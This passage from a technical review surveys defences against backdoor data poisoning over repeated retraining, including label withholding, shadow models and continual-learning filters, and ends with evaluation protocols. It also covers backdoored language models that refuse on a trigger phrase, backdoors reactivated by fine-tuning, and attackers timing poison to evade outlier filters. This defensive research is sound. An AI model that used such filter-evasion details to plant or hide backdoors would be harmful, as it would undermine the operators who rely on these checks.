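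### Correcting or withholding the label

Relabelling keeps the input but changes the label the model learns for it. The self-supervised filter by Wang, Karami and colleagues stopped the patch attack only after they added this step. Relabelling can't help against clean-label poison, whose labels are already correct. It may also harm rare classes more than deletion does. If the nearest neighbours of a rare sign belong to a common class, the rare sign gets the wrong label, and an operator who stores that label will train on the error in every later round.

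Withholding the label avoids that risk. Adaptive dataset splitting does this with its polluted pool, and Ying and Wu (2023), in *DLP*, take the idea further by trusting very few labels:

1. Train on all the data for 10 epochs. By then, the model has learned the backdoor but not much of the real task.
2. Rank the samples by entropy. Unlearn the 1% with the lowest entropy, which should be mostly poison, for 20 epochs.
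3. Keep the labels of the 1% with the highest entropy, chosen class by class. Remove all other labels and continue training with FixMatch, a method that lets the model label the remaining images itself when it is confident.

For a patch trigger on CIFAR-10, accuracy was 75.5% after the first stage, 61.2% after unlearning, and 93.1% at the end. ASR at the same points was 100%, 0.1%, and 0.2%. Ying and Wu call the 1% the filtering rate, but the method deletes nothing. The next table shows results for different filtering rates and shares of poison. Each cell gives clean accuracy, then ASR.

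| Filtering rate | 10% poison | 20% poison | 30% poison | 40% poison | 50% poison |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No defence | 91.3% / 100% | 90.2% / 100% | 89.2% / 100% | 77.9% / 100% | 71.5% / 100% |
| 0.1% | 87.3% / 34.3% | 86.9% / 33.1% | 84.3% / 39.4% | 82.0% / 66.9% | 81.6% / 79.2% |
| 1% | 93.1% / 0.2% | 93.0% / 2.0% | 92.9% / 3.2% | 90.5% / 3.7% | 92.1% / 3.7% |
| 5% | 91.2% / 0.2% | 93.2% / 2.1% | 93.0% / 3.1% | 91.0% / 3.6% | 90.4% / 5.0% |
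| 10% | 93.9% / 0.3% | 93.6% / 1.9% | 93.6% / 3.2% | 91.3% / 2.8% | 90.8% / 4.6% |

A rate of 0.1% means unlearning only 50 images and trusting the labels of 50 others, which was too few. Raising the rate above 1% made little difference. At a rate of 1% and 10% poison, at least 4,500 poisoned images stayed in the training data, yet the backdoor almost never worked. Without their false labels, these images no longer lead the model to link the trigger to the target class.

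Unlearning has to come before FixMatch. When Ying and Wu left it out, the ASR hardly fell. FixMatch relies on the model's own predictions, so a model that still has the backdoor would give triggered images the target label again. An operator who fine-tunes last month's model could have this problem even if the new data contain little poison. The method also hardly works when attackers use several target classes, and the table starts at 10% poison, much more than a slow attack would need. The method discards no images, but for a rare class it relies on a few labelled examples and the model's guesses, which are probably least accurate there.

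Deletion was a safer choice than SafeCLIP in Huang and colleagues' CLIP experiments. SafeCLIP splits the data into safe and risky pairs and trains on each group differently. It stopped the patch attack completely, but the attack success rate (ASR) was 54.5% for the colour filter and 53.6% for the blended picture, compared with 9.6% and 0.6% after deletion.

Other methods also try to avoid depending on a perfect filter or a trusted dataset. Zhao and Wressnegger, in *Adversarially Robust Anti-Backdoor Learning*, argue that training a clean model doesn't always require strict separation of poisoned and clean samples. Shen et al. (2025), in *Bi-Perspective Splitting Defense*, split the data by both meaning and loss, without any clean seeds, and report better results than earlier defences.

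### Rebalancing or selective dropping?

None of the studies discussed here compares class rebalancing with selective dropping over several retraining rounds. The table below combines results from single training runs on different data and against different attacks, so small differences mean little.

| Scheme | Poison left | Effect on clean samples of each class | Clean data needed | Computing cost |
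|---|---|---|---|---|
| Outlier deletion (CLIP) | Count not reported; ASR 0–15% | About 90% kept overall; rare subjects at risk (inferred) | None | One extra training run, about 100 GPU-hours, plus 15 minutes of scoring on four GPUs |
| Isolated gradients | Possibly much of it, if poisoned samples have similar gradients (inferred) | One-off samples at risk (inferred) | None | Repeated clustering during one run |
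| Coreset selection | 0–0.54% of the kept data | About 60% kept overall on CIFAR-10 (inferred from reported rates); hard classes stay accurate | None | 0.75–1.25 times ordinary training |
| Cluster deletion | Count varies; ASR 0–21% | Unusual benign samples lost; malicious class untouched | None | About 16 short training runs (inferred) |
| Cluster patching | All of it, partly altered; ASR 0–68% | All kept, some altered | None | Like cluster deletion (inferred) |
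| Relabelling by neighbours | Much of it, with new labels | Most kept; rare samples may get wrong labels (inferred) | None | Self-supervised training first |
| Withholding labels (DLP) | All of it, mostly unlabelled | All kept; rare classes may get poor labels (inferred) | None | Longer than ordinary training (inferred) |
| Loss weights after filtering | Whatever the filter missed, with more weight in small classes | Deleted samples stay lost | None | Almost none |

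Coreset selection has the best measured combination of low ASR, high accuracy and low compute, at least when poison makes up 1% or more of the data. Loss weights solve a different problem and can be combined with any other scheme, but they are safest after a filter that leaves very little poison in the small classes.

Being able to reverse a decision probably matters more when a model is retrained repeatedly. A wrongly deleted sample is gone, and a wrongly relabelled one does damage until someone corrects it. An operator could instead move suspect samples to a separate store with their original features and labels, leave them out of the current training run, and score them again in later rounds. A better scoring model could then return some of the 400 genuine speed-limit signs to the training set. However, each round of scoring would also risk readmitting some of the 90 captured poisoned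 pictures by mistake.

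## Using a second, restarted model for the suspect class

Most of the methods so far train the deployed model on whatever the filter leaves, so that model never learns from the clean samples the filter deletes. Wang and colleagues limit this damage in shadow learning by deploying two models. The main model, which they call the backbone, trains on all the data, including the poison. A second model, the shadow, trains only on filtered data, and the operator consults it only when the backbone assigns an input to the suspect class. If $N$ is the backbone, $N'$ the shadow and $\ell$ the suspect class, the final prediction is

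$$f(x)=\begin{cases}N(x) & \text{if } N(x)\neq\ell,\\ N'(x) & \text{if } N(x)=\ell.\end{cases}$$

In the traffic-sign example, the suspect class is "speed limit". The backbone recognises an ordinary stop sign, and its answer is final. But it has learned the backdoor, so it classifies a stop sign that has a yellow square on it as "speed limit". That picture then goes to the shadow, which should recognise the stop sign. Genuine speed-limit signs also go to the shadow.

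An input ends up in the suspect class only if both models put it there. The attack success rate (ASR) therefore cannot exceed the shadow model's, even if the backbone is completely backdoored.

### Training, stopping and restarting the shadow

Wang and colleagues designed the method for federated rounds, not retraining rounds. It works as follows:

1. The backbone trains on the updates of all clients in every round. The clients also report the backbone's training accuracy on their samples from the suspect class, and the server averages these figures.
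2. When that average changes by less than 0.05 percentage points between two rounds, the server treats the backbone as converged on the suspect class.
3. The server fits a SPECTRE filter to the clients' average representations of that class. If $\bar\alpha$ is the operator's upper bound on the malicious fraction, the threshold rejects the $1.5\bar\alpha$ share of clients with the highest scores.
4. The shadow starts from random weights and trains on the clients that pass. The server applies the same filter to new clients in later rounds.
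5. The server stops training the shadow once its accuracy on the suspect class levels off. It leaves the lowest $\bar\alpha$ share of the clients' figures out of this average, since a shadow that has not learned the backdoor should score badly on poisoned samples.
6. If the backbone's accuracy on the suspect class later changes by more than two points in one round, the server assumes that the data have shifted. It resets the shadow and repeats the process from step 2.

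Early stopping works only if the model learns the main task before the backdoor, so the filter has to make poison rare enough for that to happen.

The restart rule reacts only to sudden changes. If accuracy on the suspect class fell by one point per round for ten rounds, the rule would never trigger. An operator who retrains every month could restart the shadow on a schedule instead. The old shadow should also stay in use until the new one is ready, because the published algorithm resets the shadow before the backbone has converged again.

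### Effects on leakage and on clean data

Unlike the models in the eight defences that failed, a shadow model learns from poison only between its restart and its early stop. The next restart erases what it learned.

Restarting the shadow model does not remove poisoned data from an accumulated pool, but in these experiments the shadow model trained only on the clients' current data. Operators who already train from scratch every month would benefit only from the early stopping and from limiting the filtered model to one class.

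The backbone was trained on every image of the other classes, such as stop signs and warning signs, so the filter cannot make it worse at recognising them. The suspect class does not have this protection. If the filter removes most speed-limit signs photographed in fog, the shadow may misclassify the next one, and the backbone cannot correct the error.

The filter can also remove a lot of clean data. With a bound of 15%, it rejects 22.5% of clients, including at least 9% of the honest ones. With a bound of 45%, it rejects about two-thirds of all clients and at least 41% of the honest ones.

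### The filtering theorem

The cubic limit on surviving poison, mentioned earlier, is one case of a more general theorem. Wang and colleagues assume that the representations of the suspect class come from a mixture of two Gaussian distributions, one clean and one poisoned:

$$(1-\alpha)\,\mathcal N(\mu_c,\Sigma_c)+\alpha\,\mathcal N(\mu_p,\Sigma_p).$$

Here $\alpha$ is the malicious fraction, $\mu_c$ and $\mu_p$ are the averages of the two groups, and the covariance matrices $\Sigma_c$ and $\Sigma_p$ describe their spread. The poisoned group must vary less than the clean one in every direction, which the proof writes as $\lVert\Sigma_c^{-1/2}\Sigma_p\Sigma_c^{-1/2}\rVert\le\xi<1$. The separation between the groups, measured relative to the clean group's spread, is

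$$\rho=\bigl\lVert\Sigma_c^{-1/2}(\mu_p-\mu_c)\bigr\rVert .$$

For any positive whole number $m$, there are constants $c_m$ and $c'_m$ such that if

$$\rho\ \ge\ c_m\sqrt{\log(1/\alpha)+\xi},$$

then, with probability 9/10, the malicious fraction among the clients that pass the filter is at most $c'_m\alpha^m$. The theorem also requires $\alpha$ to be small and the number of clients to be at least of the order of $d^2/\alpha^3$, ignoring logarithmic factors, where $d$ is the number of dimensions in the representation.

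If poisoned representations lie far enough from clean ones, filtering reduces a small malicious fraction to a constant times its $m$th power. With $m=3$, a fraction of 10% falls to 0.1% times a constant. A higher power may require a greater separation. The proof works because, after SPECTRE's whitening, the direction with the most variance points towards the poisoned samples. Along that direction, most clean samples lie near the centre and most poisoned ones lie beyond the threshold.

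The early-stopping guarantee described earlier holds for up to 2.8% poison with ten classes. If 15% of clients are malicious, a cubic reduction brings the poison below 2.8% only if its constant factor is at most about 8, and the theorem does not give that factor's value.

The experiments also fall well outside the theorem's conditions. With 32 dimensions, the setting used for the SPECTRE baseline, and $\alpha=0.15$, $d^2/\alpha^3$ is about 300,000 clients, while the server sampled 50 in each round. The theorem is best read as an explanation of why the filter can work. Under the theorem, the filter can still fail one time in ten, which matters to an operator who fits a new filter at every restart.

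### Results over many rounds

The table shows shadow learning's ASR after long training on data that did not change. The operator knew the target class and the exact malicious fraction.

| Malicious clients | EMNIST | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | Tiny-ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 15% | 0.67% | 1.40% | 7.65% | 7.20% |
| 25% | 1.01% | 3.55% | 9.29% | 7.99% |
| 35% | 3.12% | 9.72% | 16.94% | 11.27% |
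| 45% | 5.02% | 18.65% | 22.47% | 15.19% |

In the longest runs, with 12,000 rounds and 3% malicious clients, the ASR under shadow learning was 0.1% on EMNIST, 0.9% on CIFAR-10, 2.7% on CIFAR-100 and 3.0% on Tiny-ImageNet. Wang and colleagues attribute the weaker results on the harder datasets to slower learning, which makes early stopping less effective.

Clean accuracy on EMNIST stayed above 99.5%. The paper does not report it by class, but if the ten classes are equally common in the test data, accuracy on each class must be at least 95%. For the other three datasets, the paper reports the ASR but not the clean accuracy, so it is unknown how much accuracy the suspect class loses when the task is harder.

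Another experiment on EMNIST tested early stopping without the backbone. With 45% malicious clients, early stopping without a filter did poorly. SPECTRE with early stopping came fairly close to the full method, so a single filtered model may be almost as good while the data stay the same.

### When the data shift

The backbone matters more when some classes become rare. After 400 rounds, Wang and colleagues reduced the EMNIST data for labels 2 to 5 from ten images per client to one. With 15% malicious clients, shadow learning had a clean accuracy of 99.7% and an ASR of 1.0%.

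They compared it with two simpler designs. The first used the shadow alone for every prediction. It performed poorly because the shadow had too few images of the four rare classes, whereas the backbone had learned those classes before the change. The second used the single filtered model with a restart every 400 rounds, and it did even worse. A restart protects against old poison but also erases what the model learned about classes that have since become rare, so an operator needs to keep another model that can still recognize them.

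The defence was much weaker when the suspect class became rare. In another test, the honest clients' images of labels 0 and 1 fell from ten each to five, then to one. Label 1 was the target, and malicious clients kept sending ten poisoned images each. With five honest images, poison rose to 26% of the target class and the ASR rose to 14.7%. With one, poison reached 64% and the ASR 74.6%. Clean accuracy stayed above 99% throughout, so an operator would have had no warning.

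When Wang and colleagues stopped the shadow model earlier by loosening its convergence threshold from 0.05 to 0.5 percentage points, the ASR fell to 4.2% and 33.8%, and accuracy fell by about one point. They say malicious clients' data rarely stay fixed while other clients' data change. But an attacker has no reason to send less poison when genuine samples become scarce, and a filter that keeps deleting the target class's clean samples from a stored pool could produce the same imbalance.

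### Unknown targets, unlike clients and changing attackers

An operator who does not know the target class has to train a shadow and a filter for each candidate class. After 50 rounds of shadow training, the server compares the suspicion scores of rejected and accepted clients in each class. The gap should be widest in the attacked class, so the server keeps only the shadows for the fifth of candidates with the widest gaps.

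On EMNIST with 30% malicious clients, this procedure found the target in all 20 runs of each setting where the operator could rule out at least one of the ten classes, and the ASR stayed near zero. When all ten classes were candidates, the server sometimes missed the target and the average ASR rose.

The server must train more shadows as the number of classes grows. For ten candidates, it trains ten shadows for 50 rounds and then keeps two. For the 43 classes of GTSRB, it would train 43 and keep nine. Any unattacked class among those nine would also depend on a model trained on filtered data, so the problem of lost clean samples would return for that class. If attackers targeted more classes than the server kept shadows for, some backdoors would go unchecked.

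Malicious clients are harder to spot when clients have very different data. Wang and colleagues tested this by giving each client the handwriting of one real person. The table compares three versions of the filter, which differ in what each client sends to the server.

| Malicious clients | One average over the suspect class | Every sample's representation | One average over all classes |
|---|---|---|---|
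| 15% | 3.1% | 1.1% | 57.2% |
| 25% | 3.8% | 1.7% | 59.1% |
| 35% | 8.4% | 3.0% | 67.6% |
| 45% | 11.1% | 5.3% | 73.6% |

The first column of results shows the standard version. Sending every sample's representation gives better protection but less privacy. An operator who holds the data centrally and can already score individual samples does not face this trade-off.

Wang and colleagues also simulated attackers who knew when the server would look for outliers. These attackers could control an average of 30% of clients over 150 rounds, but concentrated on the 30 rounds that mattered for the filter. The ASR stayed below 5% as long as they controlled less than 40% of clients in those rounds. It rose as their share approached 60%, because the poison distorted the filter, and fell beyond that, because they could control too few clients in the remaining 120 rounds. Malicious clients that trained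 their updates to resemble honest ones did no better, with an ASR of at most about 7% on EMNIST.

### Defences built for continual learning

The goal of continual learning is to train a model on a sequence of tasks, usually without access to the data from earlier tasks, and keep it accurate on all of them. A task resembles a retraining round, but in the experiments below each task brings new classes, while a traffic-sign or malware model is retrained on the same classes in every round.

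The right defence may depend on how often the attacker acts. *Theory of Continual Learning Against Data Poisoning Attacks* (2026) models the problem as a game between an attacker and a learner. For rare attacks of unlimited strength, it proposes checking recent tasks against each other in a way that earlier poison cannot bias. For frequent attacks of limited strength, it derives how strongly to restrain the model's updates, but it assumes the attacker wants to slow learning, not plant a backdoor.

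Pawlak, Twardowski and colleagues (2025), in *Addressing the Devastating Effects of Single-Task Data Poisoning in Exemplar-Free Continual Learning*, studied an attacker who controls the data of only one task. The attacker corrupts the images, for example by blurring them, but uses no trigger and leaves the labels correct. In one experiment, they split CIFAR-10 into five tasks of two classes each and blurred every training image of one class in the third task. In a model that used a standard method for preserving earlier predictions, this lowered final accuracy from 62.3% to 43.8% on the earlier tasks and from 63.9% to 50.2% on the later ones. The same blurring did not harm the other classes when a model trained on all ten at once.

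The proposed defence saves the model before each task, trains on the task, and tests whether the model changed suspiciously. If it did, the operator restores the saved model and skips the task. The test feeds the task's data through the old and new models and measures how far the average activations moved in each layer. It then adds up these distances layer by layer and compares the slope of the running total to a threshold, which comes from an early task that the operator assumes to be clean.

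The threshold was the largest value from repeated runs on the clean task. At that threshold, the test detected 80% of attacks that blurred a whole task and 60% of those that blurred half its classes, and it flagged about 2% of clean tasks. These figures probably come from a small experiment, since the percentages fit 45 clean tasks and 20 poisoned ones, although the paper describes a set in which only 8% of tasks were poisoned.

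This defence can discard clean data, because skipping a task deletes every sample in it and reduces class retention to zero for all its classes. Even a correct alarm deletes clean classes if the attacker corrupted only half of the task's classes. The test would also probably miss a typical backdoor, because a few poisoned samples would barely change the average activations. Pawlak and colleagues attacked one task per sequence and measured only detection, not accuracy after restoring the model. Their only class-by-class result is for an undefended model, which almost never predicted the blurred class.

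Lin, Ye and colleagues (2026), in *Robust Dynamic Expansion for Continual Learning under Backdoor Attacks*, did test a backdoor defence with poison in every task. They start with a large image model trained on ImageNet and never change its weights. Each new task adds a small module, called an expert, which they freeze afterwards. Training on a task has three stages:

1. **Purification.** Split each class into two clusters by the frozen model's representations. Set aside the more compact cluster, since a shared trigger may draw poisoned samples together. Keep the whole class if it has fewer than ten samples, or if the split is fairly even and the class is not unusually large.
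2. **Recovery.** Train the expert on the remaining samples for five epochs. Then let the most confident expert suggest a new label for each sample set aside, and accept the label if the sample is similar enough to that class's average.
3. **Joint training.** Train for one more epoch on the kept and recovered samples together.

When the model receives a new input, it finds the nearest class average and uses the expert for that class.

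The purification stage can strip clean classes. It picks the compact cluster regardless of size, so if a clean class splits 70/30 and the larger cluster is more compact, the filter sets aside 70% of the class. The recovery stage therefore has to bring many clean samples back. Its similarity score compares gradients of the classifier's weights for the suggested class $y$. For cross-entropy, that gradient is

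$$\nabla_{W_y}\ell=(p_y-1)\,h(x),$$

where $p_y$ is the predicted probability of class $y$ and $h(x)$ is the representation that enters the classifier. The factor $p_y-1$ changes the gradient's length but not its line of direction, and it is negative for both the sample and the reference. The angle between the gradients is therefore the same as the angle between the representations, apart from rounding, and the score adds no separate evidence from gradients.

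Lin, Ye and colleagues tested sequences of 5, 10 and 20 tasks on CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and Tiny-ImageNet, with 5% poison in each task. Against three attacks, the final attack success rate (ASR) was between 0.1% and 1.2%. Clean accuracy was about 99% on CIFAR-10 and 91–92% on the other two datasets. They did a single training run per setting, and the attackers did not adapt to the defence. They measured ASR and clean accuracy after the last task and averaged them over tasks, so we can't tell from the results how the backdoor developed from task to task or how individual classes fared.

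The measured effect of the recovery stage also differs between the two CIFAR-100 ablations. In one, adding the stage raised accuracy from 61.8% to 90.7%. In the other, removing it from the full method changed accuracy from 91.2% to 91.4%. The first comparison did not include the rule for choosing an expert, which may explain the difference. If so, recovery adds little accuracy once that rule is in place.

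These sequences are an easier test than repeated retraining in two ways. First, in the CIFAR-10 experiment where the paper names the target class, the target is class 0, which belongs to the first task. A poisoned image in any later task therefore has a label from outside that task, and the purification stage flags all such images before clustering. An operator who receives every class in every round could not use this check. Second, each class appears in only one task, and its expert stops learning after that task, so poison cannot build up in an expert over many rounds. However, freezing an expert also preserves any backdoor that has already got into it.

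## Measuring a filtering defence over several rounds

Papers on backdoor defences usually report at most one attack success rate (ASR) and one average clean accuracy, both from a single training run. *SoK* (Abad, Krček and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 183 defences, nearly all from leading AI and security conferences. Papers reported an ASR for about 65% of the defences at AI conferences and 80% of those at security conferences, but clean accuracy for only 48% and 39%. Even together, the two measures can fail to show that poison is slowly getting past the filter over several rounds, or that the model has stopped recognising one class.

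### What the usual figures hide

Suppose a model sorts images into ten equally common classes, and several rounds of filtering have removed most of the clean samples of one class.

| Accuracy | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Damaged class | 95% | 55% |
| Each of the other nine | 95% | 95% |
| Average | 95% | 91% |
| Worst class | 95% | 55% |
| Gap between best and worst class | 0 points | 40 points |

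The class loses 40 points and the average only four. With 100 classes, the average would fall by 0.4 points.

*DRoP* (Vysogorets, Ahuja and Kempe, 2024) used the last two measures in the table to study methods that shrink clean datasets by dropping less useful samples. One method, Dynamic Uncertainty, had arguably the best average accuracy on CIFAR-100 with one type of network, but it deleted entire classes when it kept only 10% of the data. Lighter deletion can be almost harmless. In *Beyond neural scaling laws* (2022), a network trained on a selected 80% of ImageNet had nearly the same accuracy in every class as one trained on all of it, with a very small loss in the hardest classes. But an operator who deletes 20% of what remains of the same pool in every round has about 11% left after ten rounds.

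The final attack success rate (ASR) depends on when the researcher stops the test. In one of Wang and colleagues' federated experiments, the model learned the main task before the backdoor, so a test that ended in between would have missed the backdoor. If the operator restarts the model regularly, the result also depends on the time since the last restart, because ASR is lowest just after one.

A broken model can also have a low attack success rate (ASR). In Abad and colleagues' tests on CIFAR-100, a defence called AIBD kept the average ASR at or below 0.1% when 0.5% or 1% of the data was poisoned, but accuracy on clean data was only about 3%.

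### Low ASR without normal behaviour

For language models, researchers often compute ASR by searching the output for one exact sentence. A small experiment posted on a forum in 2026 shows how this can mislead. Its author trained Llama-2-7B-Chat and Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct to refuse every request that contained a trigger phrase, then tried to remove the backdoor by changing the models' internal activations. For Llama-2, the setting with the lowest ASR cut it by 95%, but 69.5% of the answers were a slightly different refusal, which the search did not count. Changing an earlier layer instead gave about ten times as many good answers, but only 30% of the answers were good, less than half the expected 66%. For Qwen2.5, the ASR fell by up to 75%, but even the best setting restored only 28% of the good answers.

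The experiment covered two fairly small models, one backdoor and 256 test prompts. Another language model graded the answers. The author checked 280 of them and agreed with the model's grade on 256. The author also notes that the new score can't detect a backdoor that replaces an answer that was already wrong. The experiment tested repairs to trained models, but the same problem would affect a test of filtered training data. A better test compares the model's answers to triggered prompts with those of a model that never saw the poisoned data.

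A backdoor can also be inactive but easy to bring back. In *Uncovering, Explaining, and Mitigating the Superficial Safety of Backdoor Defense*, Min, Qin and colleagues (2024) took image models that several repair methods had brought to a low ASR and fine-tuned each one for five epochs on 1,000 images, including a few poisoned ones. For two of the best methods, the ASR rose by an average of about 82 and 85 points, while a model that had never had the backdoor kept a low ASR after the same fine-tuning. An operator who fine-tunes last month's model on data with a little new poison does something similar. The test takes little enough compute to run on a copy of the model after each round.

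### A test protocol

None of the studies discussed here measured everything that a test of repeated filtering needs. The following protocol combines their methods:

1. Divide the clean data into rounds and add a small amount of poison to each. Set aside a clean test set, and make a triggered copy of it that leaves out the target class.
2. Run the whole sequence of rounds four times: with and without poison, and with and without the filter.
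3. After every round, record the ASR, the accuracy on each class, poison recall and class retention. Also count the poisoned samples in the stored data and those the model has trained on since its last fresh start.
4. Repeat all four runs with several random seeds, changing the starting weights, the order of the data and the choice of poisoned samples.
5. Report the highest ASR in any round, the lowest accuracy of any class and the spread between seeds, along with the averages.

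The number of rounds tested should depend on how quickly poison gets through the filter. Suppose five poisoned samples survive each round, and an attack on an unfiltered model needs about 250. The attack could then take 50 rounds to succeed, and a ten-round test would probably miss it. Before testing the filter, a researcher can estimate how many poisoned samples an attack needs by training unfiltered models on increasing amounts of poison.

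Tests should also use low poisoning rates, because filtering leaves only a little poison behind. *Towards Stable Backdoor Purification through Feature Shift Tuning* (2023) reports that ordinary fine-tuning on clean data removed three common backdoors when at least 10% of the training data had been poisoned, but generally failed at 5% or less. A defence that works only at high poisoning rates may therefore fail against a slow attack.

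The random seed affects the ASR more than it affects clean accuracy. When Abad and colleagues repeated one CIFAR-100 test ten times with 0.5% poison, clean accuracy was stable for most defences, but the ASR varied widely for more than half of them. The attack itself can also be weak with some seeds. In *TARE* (2026), Xu, Xu and Zhu trained models with the WaNet attack from 11 seeds. Before any defence, the ASR was 94–99% for eight seeds but only 37–75% for the other three. A researcher who used one of those three might credit the defence for a low ASR that was due to a weak attack, so each seed also needs a run without the filter.

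Measuring worst-class accuracy reliably requires a large enough test set. With 100 test images per class and a true accuracy of 95%, chance alone moves a class's measured accuracy by about two points. If ten classes all have this true accuracy, the lowest measured accuracy will typically be more than three points below it. Comparing the lowest measured accuracy with the lowest in a control run removes most of this error.

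Poison recall is easier to interpret as how much more poison the attacker must submit. If a filter removes a share $r$ of the poison, the attacker must submit $1/(1-r)$ times as much to get the same number of samples through. Xu and colleagues point out that 90% recall raises the requirement from 250 documents to only 2,500, and 99% recall raises it to 25,000. They consider neither number a barrier for an attacker who publishes on the web. The formula holds only if recall stays the same as the attacker submits more.

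### Why the test needs never-poisoned runs

The four runs in the protocol separate the damage done by the attack from the cost of the defence. Here are invented results for the damaged class in the earlier example:

| | No filter | Filter |
|---|---|---|
| No poison | 95% | 70% |
| Poison | 93% | 55% |

The attack alone causes a loss of two points, and the filter alone causes a loss of 25. The remaining 13 points, $(93-55)-(95-70)$, are lost only when the filter and the poison are both present. A researcher who had only the bottom row would see a loss of 38 points and could not tell that 25 of them would be lost in a round without an attack.

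Abad and colleagues found that most papers did not discuss what their defence does when there is no backdoor, and recommended that all of them report it. The control without a backdoor has to go through every round with its own filter decisions, because a filter that deletes a few clean samples from one class each round causes damage gradually.

Xu and colleagues built their study around this kind of control. For each poisoned model, they trained a twin with the same settings and seed but without the poison, applied the same defence to both, and measured how much accuracy each lost. They call the twin's loss the tare, after the weight of an empty container. One of their benchmarks cannot run with zero poison, so they trained its twins on data that included up to ten poisoned images and accepted a twin only if its ASR was below 5%.

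They mostly tested defences that repair a trained model, in single training runs on CIFAR-10. In the main test, the twin lost between 0.13 and 5.70 points under seven of the eight defences. Under the eighth, ABL, which sets aside low-loss samples and unlearns them, the twin lost 33.2 points and the poisoned model lost about nine. A likely reason is that ABL always sets some samples aside, so without poison it unlearns clean ones. The damage may depend on the implementation, since ABL was among the least harmful defences in Abad and colleagues' poison-free tests on CIFAR-100.

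The twins also showed that some apparent gains from defences were due to the benchmark's training schedule. For three attacks, the benchmark never lowered the learning rate during training, so the models were less accurate than they could have been, and defences that include more training seemed to improve them. Under these settings, three defences raised the accuracy of WaNet's twins by an average of 1.84 points, but after Xu and colleagues corrected the schedule, the same defences lowered it by 0.78 points. A test over several rounds should likewise give the filtered and unfiltered models comparable training schedules.

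### How much clean data the defender has

The measured drop in accuracy from a defence also depends on how much clean data the researcher gives it. Xu and colleagues varied the amount for two defences on CIFAR-10 models without a backdoor. Fine-tuning retrains the network on clean data, and fine-pruning removes the network's least active channels before doing the same. The table shows the accuracy lost, in percentage points, averaged over nine or ten models.

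| Clean data, as a share of the training set | Fine-pruning | Fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 3.79 | 0.28 |
| 5% | 2.17 | 0.97 |
| 10% | 1.72 | 1.06 |
| 20% | 1.21 | 0.72 |
| 100% | 0.28 | −0.08 |

Fine-pruning could therefore appear to reduce accuracy a lot or hardly at all, depending on the amount of clean data. More clean data also means more training steps, which help the pruned network recover. Fine-tuning with 1% of the clean data reduced accuracy little, but on the matching poisoned models it removed none of the ten backdoors, compared with all ten at 100%. A similar test on one language model showed no clear trend. Filters that rely on known clean samples, such as BaDLoss and RPP, need the same check, and a paper should state how many of these samples the operator must have.

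The clean data must also be independent of the attack. In an early version of their code, Xu and colleagues used the same random draw to choose the images to poison and the images for the defender's clean set. The defender therefore had correctly labelled originals of exactly the images the attacker had altered, which no real operator could expect. After they made the draws independent, successful removals on CIFAR-10 fell from 47 of 48 to 37 of 48. Their estimate of the extra accuracy lost because a model was poisoned, the equivalent of the 13 points above, fell from 1.05 points to 0.02 (95% interval −0.31 to 0.34), so almost all of the original estimate had come from the overlap between the two sets.

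### What an operator can see

An operator doesn't know the trigger or which samples are poisoned, so they can't compute the attack success rate or poison recall. They can still measure some of the filter's effects on clean data.

| Measure | Researcher | Operator |
|---|---|---|
| ASR | Tests triggered inputs | Cannot measure it for an unknown trigger |
| Poison recall | Counts the planted samples that the filter removed | Can measure it only for poison planted as a test |
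| Class retention | Counts the clean samples that the filter kept | Can estimate it from verified samples or by checking deletions |
| Accuracy by class | Uses a clean test set | Can use a trusted test set |

Class counts are the easiest signal to collect. In the traffic-sign example, the filter removed 490 of the 1,100 pictures labelled "speed limit", or 45%, and 2% of every other class. The operator can't tell from these counts whether the cause is an attack, a filter that is stripping the class, or both. Checking 50 of the deleted pictures by hand would help, because about 41 would be genuine speed-limit signs. Hand-checking works for dirty-label poison, but a person may not notice a faint trigger on a correctly labelled picture.

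The operator can also mix 100 verified samples of each class into the incoming data and count how many the filter removes. The operator should add them before the filter trains its scoring model, because a model may score samples it has trained on differently from new ones. If the filter removes 40 of the 100 verified speed-limit signs, it is probably removing 30% to 50% of the genuine speed-limit signs in the incoming data, provided the verified signs resemble them.

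Accuracy by class on a trusted test set shows whether these deletions are harming the model. The test set has to come from a source the attacker cannot reach, and the operator has to update it as the data drift. Vysogorets and colleagues keep a larger share of the samples in classes with higher error on held-out data. They worked with clean data, and in a poisoned class this rule could also keep more poison.

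None of these signals rules out a backdoor, and ordinary outputs may not reveal one either. Xu and colleagues generated 100,000 texts from a language model whose backdoor worked every time, but found no fragments of the attacker's 1,000 planted outputs in them.

An operator can still test the filter on an offline copy of the system. They add poison with their own trigger, run the filter and retraining for several rounds, and measure the attack success rate (ASR) and poison recall as a researcher would. The results apply only to the kinds of attack the operator thought to include.
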